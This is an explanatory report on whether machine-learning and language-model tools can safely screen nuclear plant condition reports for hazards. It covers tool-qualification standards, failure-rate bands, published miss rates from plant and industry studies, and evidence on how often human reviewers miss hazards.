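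In September 2024 the NRC, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper gives principles for using AI safely and securely in nuclear facilities, but leaves acceptance limits to each application. The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI ranked uses by autonomy, from level 1, where software gives people insight, to level 4, where it makes decisions without human intervention. A screening tool used as an adviser would sit near the bottom of that scale. One used as a gatekeeper would sit at level 3, where people supervise its decisions, or at level 4 if nobody does.

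More specific guidance may come from a framework being developed by nuclear safety organisations in the United States, France and Germany. It is meant for evaluating software that processes ordinary language in nuclear oversight. The American case studies are about classifying event reports, with expert judgment "firmly in the loop". This is similar to screening condition reports, although the users are regulators and the records describe events that plants have already reported.

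NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, under an executive order of 29 September 2026. Anyone who looks up these statements now will therefore find unfamiliar wording. The new term covers the same technologies, so it includes a simple program that sorts reports by word counts.

### How engineers decide what evidence a tool needs

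Standards for cars, aircraft and industrial control systems include a procedure called tool qualification, which the nuclear rules lack. It determines how much evidence engineers need before they trust software that helps them build or check a product. Engineers developed it for tools such as test software and compilers, which translate source code into a running program. A plant can apply the same reasoning to condition reports, but none of these standards requires it to.

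The procedure starts with an exact description of how the tool is used, including its version and settings. The engineer then asks whether an error in the tool could put a fault into the product or let an existing fault through and, if so, whether another step would prevent or catch the error. The required evidence depends on the answers and on how much harm the product could do.

ISO 26262-8, part of the road-vehicle standard, follows this sequence most explicitly. In the 2018 edition, a tool belongs to impact class TI2 if its errors could matter. The engineer then rates confidence that an error would be detected, from TD1 (high) to TD3 (low). For a TI2 tool, these ratings correspond to tool confidence levels TCL1 to TCL3, and a tool at TCL1 needs no qualification.

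Suppose the example plant uses its tool as an adviser. The tool could label a leaking coolant valve harmless, so it is classified as TI2. The committee still reads all 20,000 reports, but the tool's suggestions can sway its members, so the plant has to justify its confidence that they would reject a wrong one. The tool is classified as TCL1 if that confidence is high, but as TCL2 if it is only medium, in which case the plant has to qualify the tool.

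Now suppose the plant lets the same tool close the 17,000 unflagged reports, including the eight misses. The running example assumes that later checks, such as operators' rounds and equipment tests, catch 95% of missed hazards. A plant would need evidence for that figure before claiming good detection, since nobody designed those checks to catch screening mistakes. A sampling audit is unlikely to catch an individual error. If auditors read 1,000 of the 17,000 closed reports, they have about a 6% chance of opening any given report. The cautious classification is TD3, which puts the tool at TCL3.

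For TCL3, the standard lists four methods of qualification: a record of successful use, an assessment of how the developer built the tool, validation, and development under a safety standard. It recommends the last two most strongly where failure could do the most harm. A plant that buys a closed language model can rarely show that the supplier followed a safety standard, so it usually has to rely on validation. This involves testing the tool against written requirements, studying the malfunctions that appear and trying abnormal inputs. The plant, not the standard, sets any maximum miss rate in those requirements, such as 0.5% of hazards. The result applies only to the version and configuration tested, so the evidence can become obsolete when a supplier updates its cloud model.

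The aviation and general industrial standards share this reasoning but draw the lines elsewhere.

| Standard | What determines the evidence | Example tool as adviser | Example tool as gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262-8 (2018) | Effect of an error and chance of detecting it | No qualification if detection is reliable | Highest of three confidence levels |
| DO-330 (2011) | Whether people verify the output, and which work the tool replaces | No qualification if people verify every answer | Lowest of five levels, or the next one up |
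| IEC 61508-3 (2010) | Whether an error can enter the running software or only hide a defect | Class T2, for tools that can hide defects | Class T2, with heavier reliance to assess |

DO-330 accompanies DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or reduces a required process and nobody verifies its output. The most demanding qualification levels are for tools that could insert an error into flight software. A checking tool that could only fail to detect an error gets the lowest level, TQL-5, because the error must already exist and other checks may still find it. The level can rise to TQL-4 for the most critical software if engineers also use the tool's result to justify dropping another check.

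This distinction fits a change EPRI recorded at one plant, which used its tool to eliminate the pre-screening steps and the screening group's meeting. By analogy, a tool that only automates the first reading would need TQL-5, while one that also eliminates the later meeting could need TQL-4. The difference matters for a black-box product because the developer has to supply more of its own requirements and test evidence at TQL-4. TQL-5 needs little information from the developer, since the user mainly has to define what the tool should do and show that it does so in the user's own setting.

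The classification in IEC 61508-3 depends least on how people use the screen's answer. Its class T2 covers tools that can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one in the running software, so the screen falls in T2 in both roles. Users of a T2 tool must assess how much they rely on it and how it might fail, then reduce the effect of those failures. Only class T3, which includes compilers, requires evidence that the tool conforms to its specification. A plant that followed only this classification could accept a gatekeeper on weaker evidence than ISO 26262-8 would require.

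Regulators are starting to write rules specifically for machine learning. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers how developers manage training data, define the conditions in which a system should work and ensure that people can oversee it. As under the older standards, developers would set and justify their own performance target for each use.

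### Failure bands and a text classifier

IEC 61508 gives failure probabilities for the safety systems themselves. It grades these systems by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 (least critical) to 4 (most critical). A traffic light might need SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls SIL 4, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies. For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, each level corresponds to a range for the average chance that it fails when needed. The last column of the table applies these ranges to the example plant's 400 hazards.

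| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Equivalent misses among 400 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 4 to 40 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 0.4 to 4 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.04 to 0.4 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.004 to 0.04 |

If each hazard record counts as an occasion when the plant needs the tool, the tool's 2% miss rate falls in the SIL 1 range and the plant's 0.5% limit falls in the SIL 2 range. A supplier might be tempted to advertise the tool as SIL 1 on that basis.

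However, these ranges apply only to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year. For functions used more often, IEC 61508 counts dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours. Eight misses a year is one about every 1,100 hours, or roughly 90 times the limit. Even if only the 5% of misses that get past later checks count as dangerous, the rate is between four and five times the limit. Whether the tool reaches SIL 1 or no level at all therefore depends on which scale someone picks.

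Hardware and software also fail for different reasons. A relay may stick after working a thousand times, and engineers can estimate how often that happens from the history of similar relays. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when it receives an input it handles wrongly, and it will usually fail again on the same input. IEC 61508 calls these failures systematic. For software, it prescribes development and testing techniques that become stricter at higher SILs, and developers can't earn a SIL by calculating a failure rate from components.

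Suppose all eight of the example tool's misses come from reports that say "weeping" where others say "leaking". The tool then misses every hazard described with that word and no others, so its 2% miss rate is the share of hazards that technicians describe as "weeping". If a new contractor's staff prefer the word, misses could double without any change in the tool. A second run on the same reports would miss the same hazards.

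NRC researchers produced a similar failure in a reactor simulator. Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, trained one model to detect abnormal behaviour in coolant recirculation pumps and another to name the fault. They used seven measurements, such as flow rates and seal pressures, and generated 500 examples of each of six faults at increasing severity. The models performed well on those faults. The researchers then simulated a leaking heat exchanger tube, a fault missing from the training data, and performance fell because the seven measurements didn't contain enough information to characterise the leak. More examples of the original six faults would not have fixed that. A text classifier could fail on a terse condition report for the same reason.

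A miss rate is still meaningful for software with systematic errors, because which reports arrive is partly a matter of chance. An informative annex in Part 7 of IEC 61508 allows statistical testing of existing software on this basis. The test inputs must have the same distribution as real ones, the tests must be independent with respect to the cause of failure, the testers must be able to detect every failure, and no failures may occur. The last condition rules out the example tool. For a screening tool, the condition about inputs is the hardest to maintain, since equipment, staff and vocabulary all change. A plant can expect a measured miss rate of 2% to continue only while the mix of reports matches the mix in the test.

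### The gap between machine learning and safety engineering

The National Academies' committee notes that safety-critical systems are commonly expected to have an error rate of one in a billion. The best image classifier it cites is right 97% of the time on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, and the resulting 3% error rate is 30 million times higher. The committee concludes that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close such a gap.

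The comparison is rough. The 97% comes from a 2019 paper on a network called EfficientNet and is the share of images for which the right label was among the network's five best guesses. Its top guess was right about 84% of the time. The image error rate is also measured per picture, whereas aviation engineers usually apply the one-in-a-billion figure to catastrophic failures per flight hour. The committee's evidence stops at the end of 2024 and it focused on physical systems such as vehicles and robots, so its figures are weak evidence of how well a current language model reads maintenance reports.

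Record screening doesn't need an error rate near one in a billion. The example plant's limit is 0.5%, and its tool's miss rate is only four times that limit. The committee's point about specifications applies more directly. An ordinary component has a written description of what it should do, while a learned component has a set of training examples. For a tool trained on past screening decisions, those decisions are the specification, including any hazards that the committee wrongly closed. The plant needs a separate written definition of a hazard, because otherwise a validation test will count the tool's answer as correct when it repeats an old mistake.

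The committee also wants developers to be able to trace an error back to training data, or to an input outside the conditions the tool was built for. It considers this virtually impossible so far for the largest models, including language models, because of their size and the amount of data used to train them. It advises designing the whole system to tolerate a component's errors. For example, a vehicle can carry radar as well as cameras, because radar may work when a camera fails. Two language models reading the same condition report are more likely to fail together, as two cameras would be.

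### How much credit a human check deserves

Chemical plants use a simple method called layer-of-protection analysis to calculate the combined effect of such safeguards. Engineers estimate how often a dangerous situation starts, then multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. They count a safeguard only if it can stop the event by itself, works independently of the initial failure and the other safeguards, and leaves evidence that an auditor can check. They commonly assume a 10% chance that an operator responding to an alarm will fail, so including the operator reduces the estimated risk tenfold. The operator must have a clear signal, enough time and a practised response.

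The running example assumed that later checks fail 5% of the time, which is twice as generous as assuming 10%. At 10%, each miss has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious event, and the plant can allow only one miss a year. If the plant claims two separate checks at 10% each, the limit rises to ten misses a year and the existing tool passes. A second check is easy to claim on paper, but it must be independent of the first. An operator's round and a management review might qualify, but two managers reading the same summary would not.

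These rules give a gatekeeper no credit for the reviewers who would have read the reports it closed, because the tool gives them no signal when it misses a hazard. Equipment tests may still earn credit, because they run on a schedule whether or not anyone has flagged a report.

If the tool only advises the committee and the committee catches nine in ten of the tool's misses, the combined miss rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, or 0.8 hazards a year, which is within even the stricter allowance. A plant can claim this reduction only after measuring how often people catch the hazards that the tool misses. The committee may catch fewer than nine in ten because it sees the tool's suggestion before deciding and may repeat the tool's errors. Using the tool as a second reader removes that influence but saves no reading. The committee and the tool would also still depend on the same few words from the technician,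 so they could miss the same hazards.

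## How have screening tools performed on real engineering records?

In tests on nuclear plant records, screening tools have missed between 0.8% and 22% of the reports they should have flagged. The tool with the lowest miss rate flagged about four reports in five, so it would have saved reviewers little reading. Utilities that use these tools in daily work report good results, but most give only overall accuracy, which can be high even when a tool misses many hazards.

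### GPT-4 on Ontario's station records

De Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, on condition reports from Ontario Power Generation. They randomly sampled 100,000 reports from a database in which people had already judged whether each report was safety-related, and 9,642 of the sampled reports were. A report counted as safety-related if it described an injury or illness among people at the station, or something that could cause one. The researchers tried several prompts (the instructions given to the model with each report) and compared the model's answers with the human judgments.

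The first prompt defined a safety event broadly, as anything that hurt someone or could put workers in unsafe conditions. GPT-4 flagged 99.2% of the safety-related reports but also 78.1% of the others. Across the whole sample, that is about 77 missed hazards and 70,600 false alarms. Only about 0.4% of the unflagged reports were safety-related, compared with 9.6% of the whole sample, so the flags were informative, but GPT-4 left only a fifth of the reports unflagged.

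De Costa and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to the company's strong safety culture. Staff tend to link almost any problem to safety because the station sets priorities that way, and even a report about a technical fault often mentions safety. The researchers therefore asked health and safety staff how managers judge whether a report is safety-related, and added three criteria to the prompt. In a trial on 10,000 reports, accuracy rose from 29.3% to 51.1%. They report recall on safety records as 46.1%, but also say that the model still flagged far too many reports. These results fit together better if 46.1% is the share of harmless reports that the model cleared, in which case it flagged about 98% of the safety records.

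The next revision added instructions for GPT-4 to ignore corrective actions unless they dealt with a direct threat to people, and to ignore very unlikely harm. This cut false alarms sharply, but recall was only 89.3%. In the final version, the model also gave each report a score from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 70, it found 78% of the safety records and cleared 77% of the rest.

The table below applies these rates to the full Ontario sample and to the example plant. Only the broad prompt's figures come from a run on all 100,000 reports, so the other rows are estimates.

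| Prompt | Recall | Ontario: missed hazards | Ontario: false alarms | Example plant: missed hazards | Example plant: records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition | 99.2% | 77 | 70,600 | 3 | 15,700 |
| Unlikely harm excluded | 89.3% | 1,030 | 20,100 | 43 | 4,700 |
| Score with threshold of 70 | 78% | 2,120 | 20,800 | 88 | 4,800 |

De Costa and colleagues call the scored version their best result, but on these figures the previous version missed half as many hazards and raised slightly fewer false alarms. The score does let a plant adjust the threshold, which a yes-or-no answer does not. None of the three versions would work well as a gatekeeper at the example plant. The broad prompt comes close to the illustrative limit of two misses a year, but staff would still have to read 15,700 reports.

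The true number of misses could be higher, because the test left out some of the station's reports. Reports entered the database only if they matched certain search criteria, and people then reviewed them. If the search had found nine in ten of the station's safety records, about 1,070 would have gone untested in addition to the 9,642 in the sample, compared with the 77 that the broad prompt missed. GPT-4 might have found most of these, but reports without the usual search terms may also be harder for a model to recognise.

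The researchers also revised their prompts after studying the model's mistakes, and they do not describe holding back a separate set of reports for a final test. Their last prompt includes a rule that any report mentioning the Joint Health & Safety Committee is a safety event. This probably matches how the station labels its reports, but because the rule is about paperwork, other plants have no reason to expect the same benefit from it.

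Reports about injuries may also be easier to screen than reports about equipment. De Costa and colleagues point out that GPT-4 can recognise that somebody touched a hazardous substance without understanding the job they were doing. A model needs to know more about the plant to recognise that a slow leak threatens a cooling system. However, GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model may do much better on both kinds of report. The researchers also suggested a chatbot that would ask employees for more detail as they write a vague report. That might help more than a better classifier when a report says only "gland leaking".

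### A 2% miss rate and a claim of zero

The Exelon project described earlier reported a much lower miss rate than Ontario's final prompt. On test data, its neural network missed 6% of the reports it should have caught. When Alvey and colleagues combined the network with other measures, the miss rate fell to 2%, the same as the example tool's. It was 0% on the training data, which the developers used to build the system. A plant should ask whether a supplier's figure comes from test data or training data.

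It is harder to tell how many false alarms came with the 2% miss rate. The slides give a false discovery rate of 20%, which normally means that a fifth of the flagged reports are false alarms. But they also describe the measure as the fraction that staff will have to evaluate because of false alarms, which could mean a fifth of all reports. At a plant with 40 serious issues in 20,000 reports a year, about the prevalence in Exelon's data, the first meaning gives about ten false alarms a year, which would be remarkable. The second gives about 4,000, and the tool would still be useful.

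A supplier, the engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes, has made a stronger claim. Hodges, who presented the technical part of the Exelon slides, works there. According to *Using Machine Learning to Mitigate Risk in Nuclear Power Plants*, an undated article by Hess and Hodges on the company's website, a neural network checked an independent set of condition reports with "zero missed high safety significance" reports and less than 15% false positives. These numbers resemble the slides' results on training data, which were 0% and 15%. The article may describe a different test, since it counts only the most significant failures.

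The article doesn't report how many significant failures the set contained, and without that number a claim of zero misses is close to meaningless. If the set contained ten, a tool that misses one in 20 would still have about a 60% chance of finding them all.

### Newer models on car hazards

Researchers have tested more recent language models on a related task in the car industry. Under ISO 26262, engineers list what could go wrong with a vehicle and rate each hazardous event by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. A lookup table turns the three ratings into a safety class from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding), or QM (quality management) for events that need no special safety measures.

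*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 of these analyses from industrial projects and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. All the cases involved the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force the driver didn't ask for. The models received the road layout, weather, speeds and other details, along with three worked examples from similar cases. Certified safety engineers supplied the reference answers.

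OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best on the safety class, with a macro-F1 of 0.261 out of a possible 1. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. GPT-5.5 chose the right class in 41.5% of cases. Simple hand-written rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, had a macro-F1 of 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

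Macro-F1 is a poor guide to misses, though, because it penalises overrating hazards as well as underrating them. In one of the study's examples, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of an already slowing car. A model underestimated how easily people could avoid a collision, so it put the event in class D when the experts had chosen B. That error would waste engineering effort, but it wouldn't cause anyone to overlook the hazard.

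The closest thing to a miss is when a model labels a case QM that experts put in class A, B or C. On average, the nine models did this for 14.9% of the cases that experts put in those three classes. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering, the rate rose to 41.0%. For class C, the most serious class in the collection, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Yet overall accuracy improved for at least six of the nine models. The collection is skewed towards QM, so a model that answers QM more often can be more accurate overall and still miss more hazards.

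The models were much better at describing a hazard than at rating it, although their descriptions left things out. With worked examples alone, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for preserving the chain of events that led to the harm. In one case the expert described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a straight road and left out the distance, which affects whether the driver has time to react. A reviewer who read only the model's description would not know that these details were missing.

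Unlike condition-report screening, SAFARI starts every case from a known malfunction, so the models never had to detect that something was wrong. They were also given tidy fields instead of a technician's notes, and had to choose among several classes instead of answering yes or no. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in judgment, since the two engineers who reviewed each case agreed about 90% of the time before a senior colleague resolved the rest. The 14.9% is therefore a reason for a plant to test how its own tool ranks serious hazards, but a weak basis for predicting the result of that test.

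### Tools that meet unfamiliar records

A tool can do well on records like those it was trained on and fail on a slightly different collection. Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, trained six small neural networks on more than 100,000 reports of severe injuries from the US workplace safety regulator. Four assigned standard codes, for example for the part of the body injured. The other two flagged whether the worker went to hospital and whether there was an amputation. On 15,439 unseen reports from the same database, the hospital flag was right 93.1% of the time and the amputation flag 98.9%.

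The researchers then ran the networks on reports of deaths in highway construction, although the training data had contained no deaths. One researcher labelled 100 of these reports before looking at any of the networks' output. The amputation network flagged 39 of them, none of which described an amputation. The hospital network flagged 99, and its output matched the researcher's labels for only 37 of the 100.

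Smetana and colleagues call these flags degenerate, meaning that they carry almost no information. A flag that is nearly always yes can have excellent recall, as GPT-4 did with the broad prompt, but it doesn't help reviewers decide what to read. A flag that is always no can appear even more accurate. The language model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite marked amputation as absent in all 100 reports, matching the researcher every time. The sample contained no amputations, so this result is no evidence that the model could detect one.

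The two yes-or-no flags also changed which system appeared to be best. Averaged over all six fields, Gemini agreed with the researcher 62.0% of the time and the neural networks 57.2%. Without the flags, the networks led by about 61% to 48%. The task was to code accidents that had already happened, so these averages are not miss rates. The researchers had switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison may understate what those models can do.

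Moving a tool between nuclear plants can cause a similar problem. Alvey and colleagues tested one utility's model on another's condition reports. One model's score fell from 84% on its own utility's reports to 77% on the other's, and another's fell from 90% to 75%. A model trained on both utilities' reports did at least as well as each utility's own model. The slides don't break these scores down into misses and false alarms. Still, a plant that buys a tool developed elsewhere has good reason to test it on its own reports first, and perhaps to train it on them.

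### An answer key with gaps

Some of the most valuable records to find describe incidents in which nobody was hurt but somebody easily could have been, such as a heavy object falling from a crane onto an empty walkway. The 2024 study *Automatic identification of incidents involving potential serious injuries and fatalities (PSIF)* tried to detect such incidents. The team, at the safety software company VelocityEHS, had nearly 2.2 million incident records from the company's customers. A panel of three experts had confirmed only 2,734 of them as potentially serious or fatal.

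That was too few to train on, and nobody had confirmed any records as harmless. The developers therefore labelled a record as potentially fatal if it had a "yes" in any of certain incident-form fields that strongly suggested a serious incident. This raised the number of positive examples to about 70,000. They labelled all the other records as harmless. Removing incomplete and older records left 783,000, including 47,000 positives, and the developers used a fifth of these for testing. They hid the fields used for labelling from the classifier so that it couldn't simply copy the rule.

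This is a sensible way to train a classifier, but the test mostly measures agreement with the rule. Suppose the falling object's record had no "yes" in the chosen fields and the experts never saw it. The answer key would list it as harmless, so the test would count a miss as a correct answer and a flag as a false alarm. The Ontario test left such incidents out of the count, but this one could raise the classifier's score for missing them.

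The developers tuned the classifier with F2, a recall-weighted version of the F1 score like the one Berry suggests:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

The developers' method scored four percentage points higher on F2, a measure that favours recall, than the best of the simpler methods they tried. That simpler method, which relied on word frequencies, had higher recall at the thresholds they tested. The developers note that they could exceed its recall by lowering their own threshold, though this would reduce precision somewhat. A tool can therefore score higher on F2 and still miss more, so a plant with a fixed limit on misses should set each tool's threshold to meet that limit and then see which tool flags fewer records.

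About half of the incidents the classifier flagged were potentially serious according to the answer key. Customers review every flagged incident, so a false alarm takes a little of their time. They wouldn't normally review the incidents the classifier didn't flag.

### Results from working plants

The best public account of daily use is still EPRI's 2022 survey of eight US utilities. Three of them did not respond and had published nothing, so the survey may leave out some of the less successful projects. EPRI also hired a company with a commercial interest in the subject, Nuclearn, which sells AI tools to nuclear plants, to prepare the report. The report's principal investigators were B. Fox and J. Vincent, and De Chant (2025), in *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI*, names Bradley Fox and Jerrold Vincent as the company's founders.

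This could affect the report's advice more than its numbers. The report suggests that utilities consider hiring a vendor or experienced contractors, and lists relying on in-house teams as having had mixed results. Yet the utility that had automated the most, which EPRI calls Utility G, built its system with its own staff and free software.

| Utility | What it built | Reported result | Status in 2022 |
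|---|---|---|---|
| D | IBM's Watson cloud service, trained on 750 annotated reports | 96.9% accuracy on priority, 83.1% on severity | In use |
| E | In-house pilot combining rules with machine learning | About 79% accuracy | Stopped after the pilot |
| G | In-house neural networks | 100% accuracy on severity for automated reports | About 20% of reports fully automated |

At Utility D, "priority" means whether a report describes a condition adverse to quality. The system's accuracy on that field started at 82.8% and improved with more training and feedback. It got both priority and severity right in 80.0% of reports. At 9,000 reports a year, 96.9% accuracy on priority leaves about 280 errors. If a fifth of the reports were adverse, as in EPRI's usual split, the system could have missed anywhere from none of the 1,800 adverse reports, if every error was a false alarm, to 15.5% of them, if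 every error was a miss. The survey does not include the actual miss rate.

Utility E decided that about 79% accuracy was not enough to automate anything. If its reports followed the usual split between categories, a program that put every report in the lowest category would have been right 80% of the time. Utility E's staff got their best results by applying hand-written rules first and then machine learning, but they had no further plans for the system.

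Utility G has the most impressive result, but it also needs the most interpretation. After nearly two years in advisory mode, the utility fully automated screening for 20% of its reports, or about 4,000 a year. Full automation was only about a year old when EPRI published the survey, and the utility had set cautious limits on which reports qualified. Those 4,000 are probably the easiest to judge and may contain very few hazards. The utility planned to loosen its thresholds, but a perfect record on easy reports is weak evidence of how the tool would perform on harder ones.

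A perfect record also depends on how hard anyone looks for errors. EPRI found no specific method of quality control in any of the projects. Most relied on the people who already reviewed nearly all of the tool's output as part of normal screening. Utility G's automated reports received only the management review, and a manager skimming a list of closed reports may miss one with the wrong severity. To support a claim of 100%, the utility would need experts to reread a random sample.

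EPRI also concluded that no utility was monitoring its system as a core piece of business software. Its entry for another utility says that a tool that looks for certain equipment failures was monitored, so EPRI may have meant that no utility's monitoring met the standard it had in mind. Monitoring is important because changes elsewhere in the plant can affect a tool's performance. In EPRI's example, a plant renames "Mechanical Maintenance B" as "Valve Maintenance One". A human screener learns the new name in a day, but a model that associates the old name with certain decisions may start to make mistakes.

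Test results can also be too optimistic because of what EPRI calls forward leak. Plants add information to a report after the screening decision, such as the actions they assigned. If the training data include these later entries, a model can learn to infer the decision from them. It then does very well in testing but fails in daily use, when it has to screen reports before those entries exist. At Utility G, the team building a tool to detect equipment failures had to work out what staff had known at the time of each past decision and remove any other information. Before accepting a supplier's figures, a plant could ask for a test on reports as they looked when the committee first saw them.

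Public agencies also leave out miss rates. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics used language models on more than 19,000 near-miss reports from shipping companies. Lemons, Bohlman and colleagues report in an undated summary, *Applying Large Language Models to Maritime Near-Miss Safety Data Analysis*, that the share of records with a stated cause rose from less than 2% to nearly 100%, with more than 85% accuracy. They also say the models "effectively identified" events that could have had serious consequences, but they give no recall for them. A model could label causes correctly in most records and still miss many of the dangerous ones.

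### AI tools in US plants in 2026

AI has spread quickly through the US nuclear industry since EPRI's survey. By October 2026, companies had offered AI tools for nearly all of the country's 94 reactors, and operators had accepted them for most, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Nuclearn told the magazine that more than 65 US partners use its products. A year earlier, De Chant reported the company's figure as more than 65 reactors worldwide, so the two counts may measure different things.

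The other main product is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the Californian company Atomic Canyon developed with EPRI and two other industry organisations. Plants tried it for six months before its general launch in August 2026. Constellation Energy, an early user, operates 21 reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International. NIVA answers plain-language questions by searching regulations, industry standards and technical reports, and it has a second assistant for operating experience, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) also describes it as a way for plant staff to search huge numbers of documents.

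Wide adoption of these assistants is therefore little evidence that automated hazard screening works. IEEE Spectrum stresses that NIVA and Nuclearn's language models send their output to people and are kept out of plant operations. *AI in nuclear operations* (Martin and Tylecote, 2026), a sponsored article in a trade publication, describes the results so far across nuclear utilities as mixed.

A search assistant can still miss hazards even though a person reads its answers, because that person sees only the reports it returns. If an engineer asks whether a certain type of valve has failed before and the assistant returns ten reports, the engineer may never learn of an eleventh. The owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California says that its version of Atomic Canyon's software should cut searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM. Plant staff would also need to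 know what share of the relevant documents the software finds.

In their highway study, Smetana and colleagues tested a basic search on 965 accident reports that they had already matched to 46 kinds of road work. They searched for each kind using a short description and checked how many of the matching reports came back. The best of five general-purpose search models placed an average of 61.5% of them among its first 100 results. A planner who read all 100, more than a tenth of the collection, would still have missed an average of 38.5% of the relevant accidents. The search did best on work with distinctive equipment, such as wood chippers, and worst on routine paving jobs, whose reports use much the same words. NIVA uses its own models and may do far better, but a plant could test it the same way with a few dozen past problems whose records its engineers already know.

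## How many hazards do people miss, alone and with a tool?

A plant that tests a tool on past problems also needs to know how many of those problems its own engineers would have missed. Nuclear plants have mostly anecdotes about this, and the measurements come from other work, such as inspecting parts, planning construction jobs, reading mammograms and searching software documents. In those studies people often miss 15% of what they are looking for, and sometimes more than half. Adding human reviewers to a tool helps only if they read the records the tool set aside, and reviewers who have already seen the tool's answer tend to repeat its misses.

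### Measuring the human baseline

EPRI estimates from anecdotal experience that manual screening has an error rate of 1% to 2% for highly important fields and above 25% for trend codes. It attributes the errors to unclear boundaries between categories, changing circumstances, differences in training and experience, and typing mistakes.

Like the earlier accuracy figures, these rates don't separate missed hazards from false alarms. At the example plant, a 2% error rate in the severity field would mean 400 wrong entries, which could include all 400 hazards or none. The figure for trend codes is even less useful here, because a plant may have hundreds of codes and several can fit one report.

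Berry (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Tools for Hairy Requirements Engineering Tasks*, describes how to measure what he calls humanly achievable recall. Several experts search the same documents separately, then agree on a joint list of correct answers. The baseline is the average share of that list each expert found alone. Berry also wants a record of how long each search took, because nobody can reconstruct these figures later.

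At the example plant, three engineers could read the same 2,000 reports, which would contain about 40 hazards. If they found 32, 34 and 36 of the 40 on their agreed list, the baseline would be the average, 85%. This method somewhat overstates the share of hazards that people find, because a hazard that all three missed never gets onto the list.

The lowest baseline Berry has calculated is 32.95%, the average recall of only two people. It comes from an experiment that Hayes, Dekhtyar and Osborne published in 2003, in which two junior analysts found 23.0% and 42.9% of the links between high-level and low-level software requirements. A senior analyst spent nine hours on a larger set and found 43.9% of its 41 links. All three felt that not knowing the system held them back. At the other extreme, three judges who searched short reviews of phone apps for comments on qualities such as usability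 had an average recall of 93%. An engineer reading reports about their own plant knows the system far better than those analysts did, but the task requires far more knowledge than searching app reviews.

Studies of inspection and hazard planning are closer to a plant's work. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015), 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex examined 140 parts. They rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (Carter and Smith, 2006) compared the hazards listed in British contractors' written work plans with those the contractors should have listed. The plans listed at most 89.9% of those hazards on a nuclear project, and at most 72.8% and 66.5% on the other two projects.

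A miss rate of 15% is therefore reasonable for illustration, but it can't replace a plant's own measurement. People working alone at that rate would miss 60 of the example plant's 400 hazards a year, compared with eight for the tool. Although the tool misses far fewer, it still isn't safe enough, as the earlier risk calculation showed.

### Rare hazards are easier to overlook

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping pictures of objects, a task loosely modelled on baggage screening. When half of the pictures contained a tool, they missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

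Hasty keypresses may explain part of this. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let volunteers take back an answer, and most of the effect disappeared. But a test on working radiologists suggests that haste isn't the whole explanation. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

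All three experiments used images, so the effect may not carry over to reading text. If it does, a test on 100 reports, half of which describe hazards, would overstate how well engineers catch hazards in ordinary reports, of which only 2% describe hazards.

The tool also changes how often each reader sees a hazard. About 13% of the example plant's flagged records describe hazards, so people who read only those are likely to be more alert than people who read everything. Of the 17,000 unflagged records, one in 2,125 describes a hazard. Someone reading 80 of them a day would see a hazard about once every five weeks, and could easily come to expect none.

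### Which arrangements can catch the tool's misses

People who review only the records a tool flags can't recover the hazards it missed, and they may reject some that it found. If the tool flags 98% of hazards and reviewers wrongly reject 15% of those, the combined recall is 98% × 85%, or 83.3%, and the plant misses about 67 hazards a year. The real loss should be smaller, because checking a flagged record is usually easier than finding a hazard unaided, but the plant will still miss at least the eight hazards that the tool doesn't flag.

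If people read every record and either they or the tool can raise a concern, a hazard gets through only when both miss it:

combined miss rate = tool's miss rate × share of the tool's misses that people also miss

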